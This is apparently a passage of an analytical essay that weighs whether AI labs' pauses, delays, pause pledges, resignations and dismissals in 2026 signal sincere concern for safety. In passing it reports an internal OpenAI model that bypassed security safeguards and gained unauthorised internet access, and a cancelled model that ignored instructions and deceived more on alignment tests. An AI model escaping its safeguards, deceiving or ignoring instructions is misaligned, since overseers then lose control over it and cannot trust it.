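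The September pause is ambiguous in the same way. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the same month. It had found that the model was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, also cited poor results on alignment tests and more deception. Customers wouldn't want a model that ignores them, so a reckless company might have cancelled it too. OpenAI also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the next day at a fifth of Astra's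 price. The cancellation would be stronger evidence of care if Astra had worked well for customers and had only faults they would never notice.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He said no particular incident or security concern had prompted the decision, which would make it a better signal than OpenAI's pauses. However, Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations earlier in the year, so it too had failures to correct.

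Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. No outsider saw the original date, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough to start. The post also reports some of the best evidence for the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it had decided to put off pretraining by "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so investors and other outsiders have more reason to believe the disclosure than an essay. METR's team inside the company may also be able to see when training starts.

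The prospectus doesn't show how much Anthropic gave up. The company kept releasing finished products, including two new models on 9 November, and Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continue. But he also says that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These moves may be a better signal than the date. A company that only wanted good publicity could announce a delay without moving its engineers, and employees would know if it falsely claimed to have moved them.

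The company may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Again, the estimate is his. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see.

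### Promises that depend on rivals

In June, Anthropic proposed a system for temporarily pausing frontier development worldwide, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. Neither company committed to stopping alone. Fudan University describes a proposal of this kind that would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification.

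A laboratory can reasonably refuse to stop unless others do too, because the world may be no safer if one careful laboratory stops and four careless ones carry on. Financial Express compares the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which both sides understood the danger but neither could assume that the other would hold back.

A promise to pause only if every rival agrees also commits a company to very little. If a company has four rivals and each independently has a 30% chance of agreeing, all four will agree only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). A reckless company could sign, take the credit and expect never to have to stop. As long as one rival refuses, sincere and insincere companies will both carry on, so outsiders can't tell them apart by waiting.

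But a sincere company can try to make the condition easier to meet. It could say in advance which rivals must join and what evidence of their compliance it would accept, or pay for ways to verify a pause. It could also change its own plans without waiting for anyone, as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the laboratories were free to do. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports Amodei's reply that companies at least need an exemption from competition law, because a court might treat a collective slowdown as collusion. That risk is a good reason not to coordinate, but it doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, so Anthropic's November delay is more informative than its June proposal.

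Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on 22 November. Developers would agree not to build models beyond a certain level until people were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he would base the level partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

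perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of text, or tokens, that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. If the probability were always one in two, the perplexity would be 2, so a lower perplexity means a better model.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, and a developer can track it throughout pretraining. But it depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so the laboratories would have to agree on both. Models also learn many skills in later training that does little to improve their prediction of ordinary text. A perplexity limit alone would miss these gains, which may be why Pachocki wants other measurements as well.

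*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Altman supported Pachocki's proposal, but that Pachocki named no initial limit or starting date. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Tech Trenches found no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body in that statement either. Until someone proposes a number, OpenAI gives up nothing by agreeing. If OpenAI accepted a limit just beyond its current best model, it would be among the first companies to have to stop, so its agreement would be much better evidence.

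### Researchers who leave

Employees can also give something up. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He reportedly lost shares that had not yet vested. Financial Express reports that he had worked on pretraining, while Hindustan Times reports that he had worked on safety. If he had worked on pretraining, he was also criticizing his own work, which would make his warning more persuasive.

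Giving up unvested shares is an imperfect signal, because anyone who resigns usually loses them, even if they leave for a better-paid job. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave up equity so that he would be free to criticise the company. That loss was more closely tied to speaking out, and a researcher leaving for other reasons would have had little cause to accept it.

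Where people go after resigning also matters. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in the same year, complaining that his team was "struggling for compute" although the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. He then joined Anthropic. His departure is evidence about OpenAI, but it isn't evidence that he thought companies should stop building frontier models. Coxon left the industry, so his resignation is stronger evidence about the whole race.

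David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned shortly before publishing his reasons on 3 October. He isn't especially worried about human extinction. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that frontier laboratories should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes or reactors safe, which other people can check. Joshua Achiam, who was still at OpenAI and had nothing obvious to gain by agreeing, called the criticism that AI safety had borrowed too little from other fields "substantial and correct".

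Robinson hired a public relations firm, though he says he alone decided to speak out. Hiring the firm shows that he wanted attention, as would be expected of someone trying to change an industry. OpenAI replied, in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it works more with outside evaluators, is improving its monitoring, and pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses did happen. But Robinson complains that OpenAI tends to release systems first and strengthen the safeguards after finding problems, and a pause after an accident fits that description.

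People who resign in protest are as self-selected as people who join. The most worried employees are the most likely to leave, and contented ones who leave rarely write publicly about it. Suppose a careful laboratory and a reckless one each have 200 safety staff, and each person's chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year is 1% at the careful laboratory and 4% at the reckless one. At least one person will do so in 87% of years at the careful laboratory and in almost every year at the reckless one. Learning that at least one person resigned this way in a year should therefore raise an outsider's suspicion of recklessness from 50% to only 54%. Eight such resignations in one year would raise it above 99%, provided that people decided independently. The decisions in 2026 may not have been independent, since Mowshowitz thinks Coxon's departure encouraged others to speak.

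When people leave a research group, outsiders rarely know how large it was. In 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of human-level AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. A loss of nearly half is hard to attribute to a few unusually anxious people, although the estimate comes from a critic and some may have left for ordinary reasons.

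Continuing to work at a laboratory is weak evidence that someone thinks it is safe. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, agreed publicly with Coxon and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. He may stay because he thinks he can lower that chance from inside, and he may also like his salary and colleagues.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

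At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It told the news agency AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three had recently written publicly about the dangers of AI. In September, Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so.

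Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking anything. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not elaborate.

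Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, and someone can break such a rule while trying to keep an outside investigator properly informed. The researchers did not choose to leave, so losing their jobs doesn't support their account as a resignation might. Both they and OpenAI have reputations to defend, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. METR could help by saying whether it received anything it shouldn't have.

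Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make later evidence harder to interpret. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that their former colleagues might now be afraid to speak. Employees' silence is mildly reassuring if they feel free to talk, but outsiders can learn very little from it if employees think they could lose their jobs for giving a warning or talking to METR.

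### Warnings that help to sell the product

Many people suspect that the companies' warnings are advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public, at about the time they were discussing a slowdown. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that this looked like "pre-IPO marketing". He thinks the talk of a slowdown is meant to calm a public that is turning against AI. Sacks has made a different accusation, that Anthropic is "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would hold back its competitors.

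Tom's Hardware quotes Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, as saying many of these beliefs are "very genuinely held". He still worries that the companies could form a "safety cartel", because cheap Chinese models threaten their business and strict rules might protect it. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious but thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns.

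There is fairly strong evidence that the beliefs are sincere. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before Anthropic existed or had anything to sell. Coxon and Robinson repeated much of the warning after leaving the companies. Amodei's warnings have also drawn open hostility from the president and accusations of hype.

The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence than it looks. Tech Trenches observes that every warning this year came close to a product launch or a fundraising event. But according to Daily Sabah, each company was releasing a model every four to six weeks. At that rate, every date is within about three weeks of one of its launches, so even a warning issued on a random day would look suspicious.

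Investors' reactions make it harder to treat the November delay as a costly signal. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay in an essay. Funds that follow a stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. But if investors do reward caution, a higher share price can offset the cost of a delay, and a reckless company would have the same reason to announce one.

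A company can believe its own warning and still profit from it. To gauge how much the profit affects its behaviour, outsiders can look at whether the rules it asks for would restrict the company itself. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In his November essay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing, government power to block dangerous models, and a federal law that would leave states free to be stricter in most areas. These rules would slow Anthropic down, but a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford to comply more easily than a newcomer can.

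In October, however, Politico had reported on a draft bill Anthropic was promoting to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. The next version Anthropic takes to Congress will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay or the share price.
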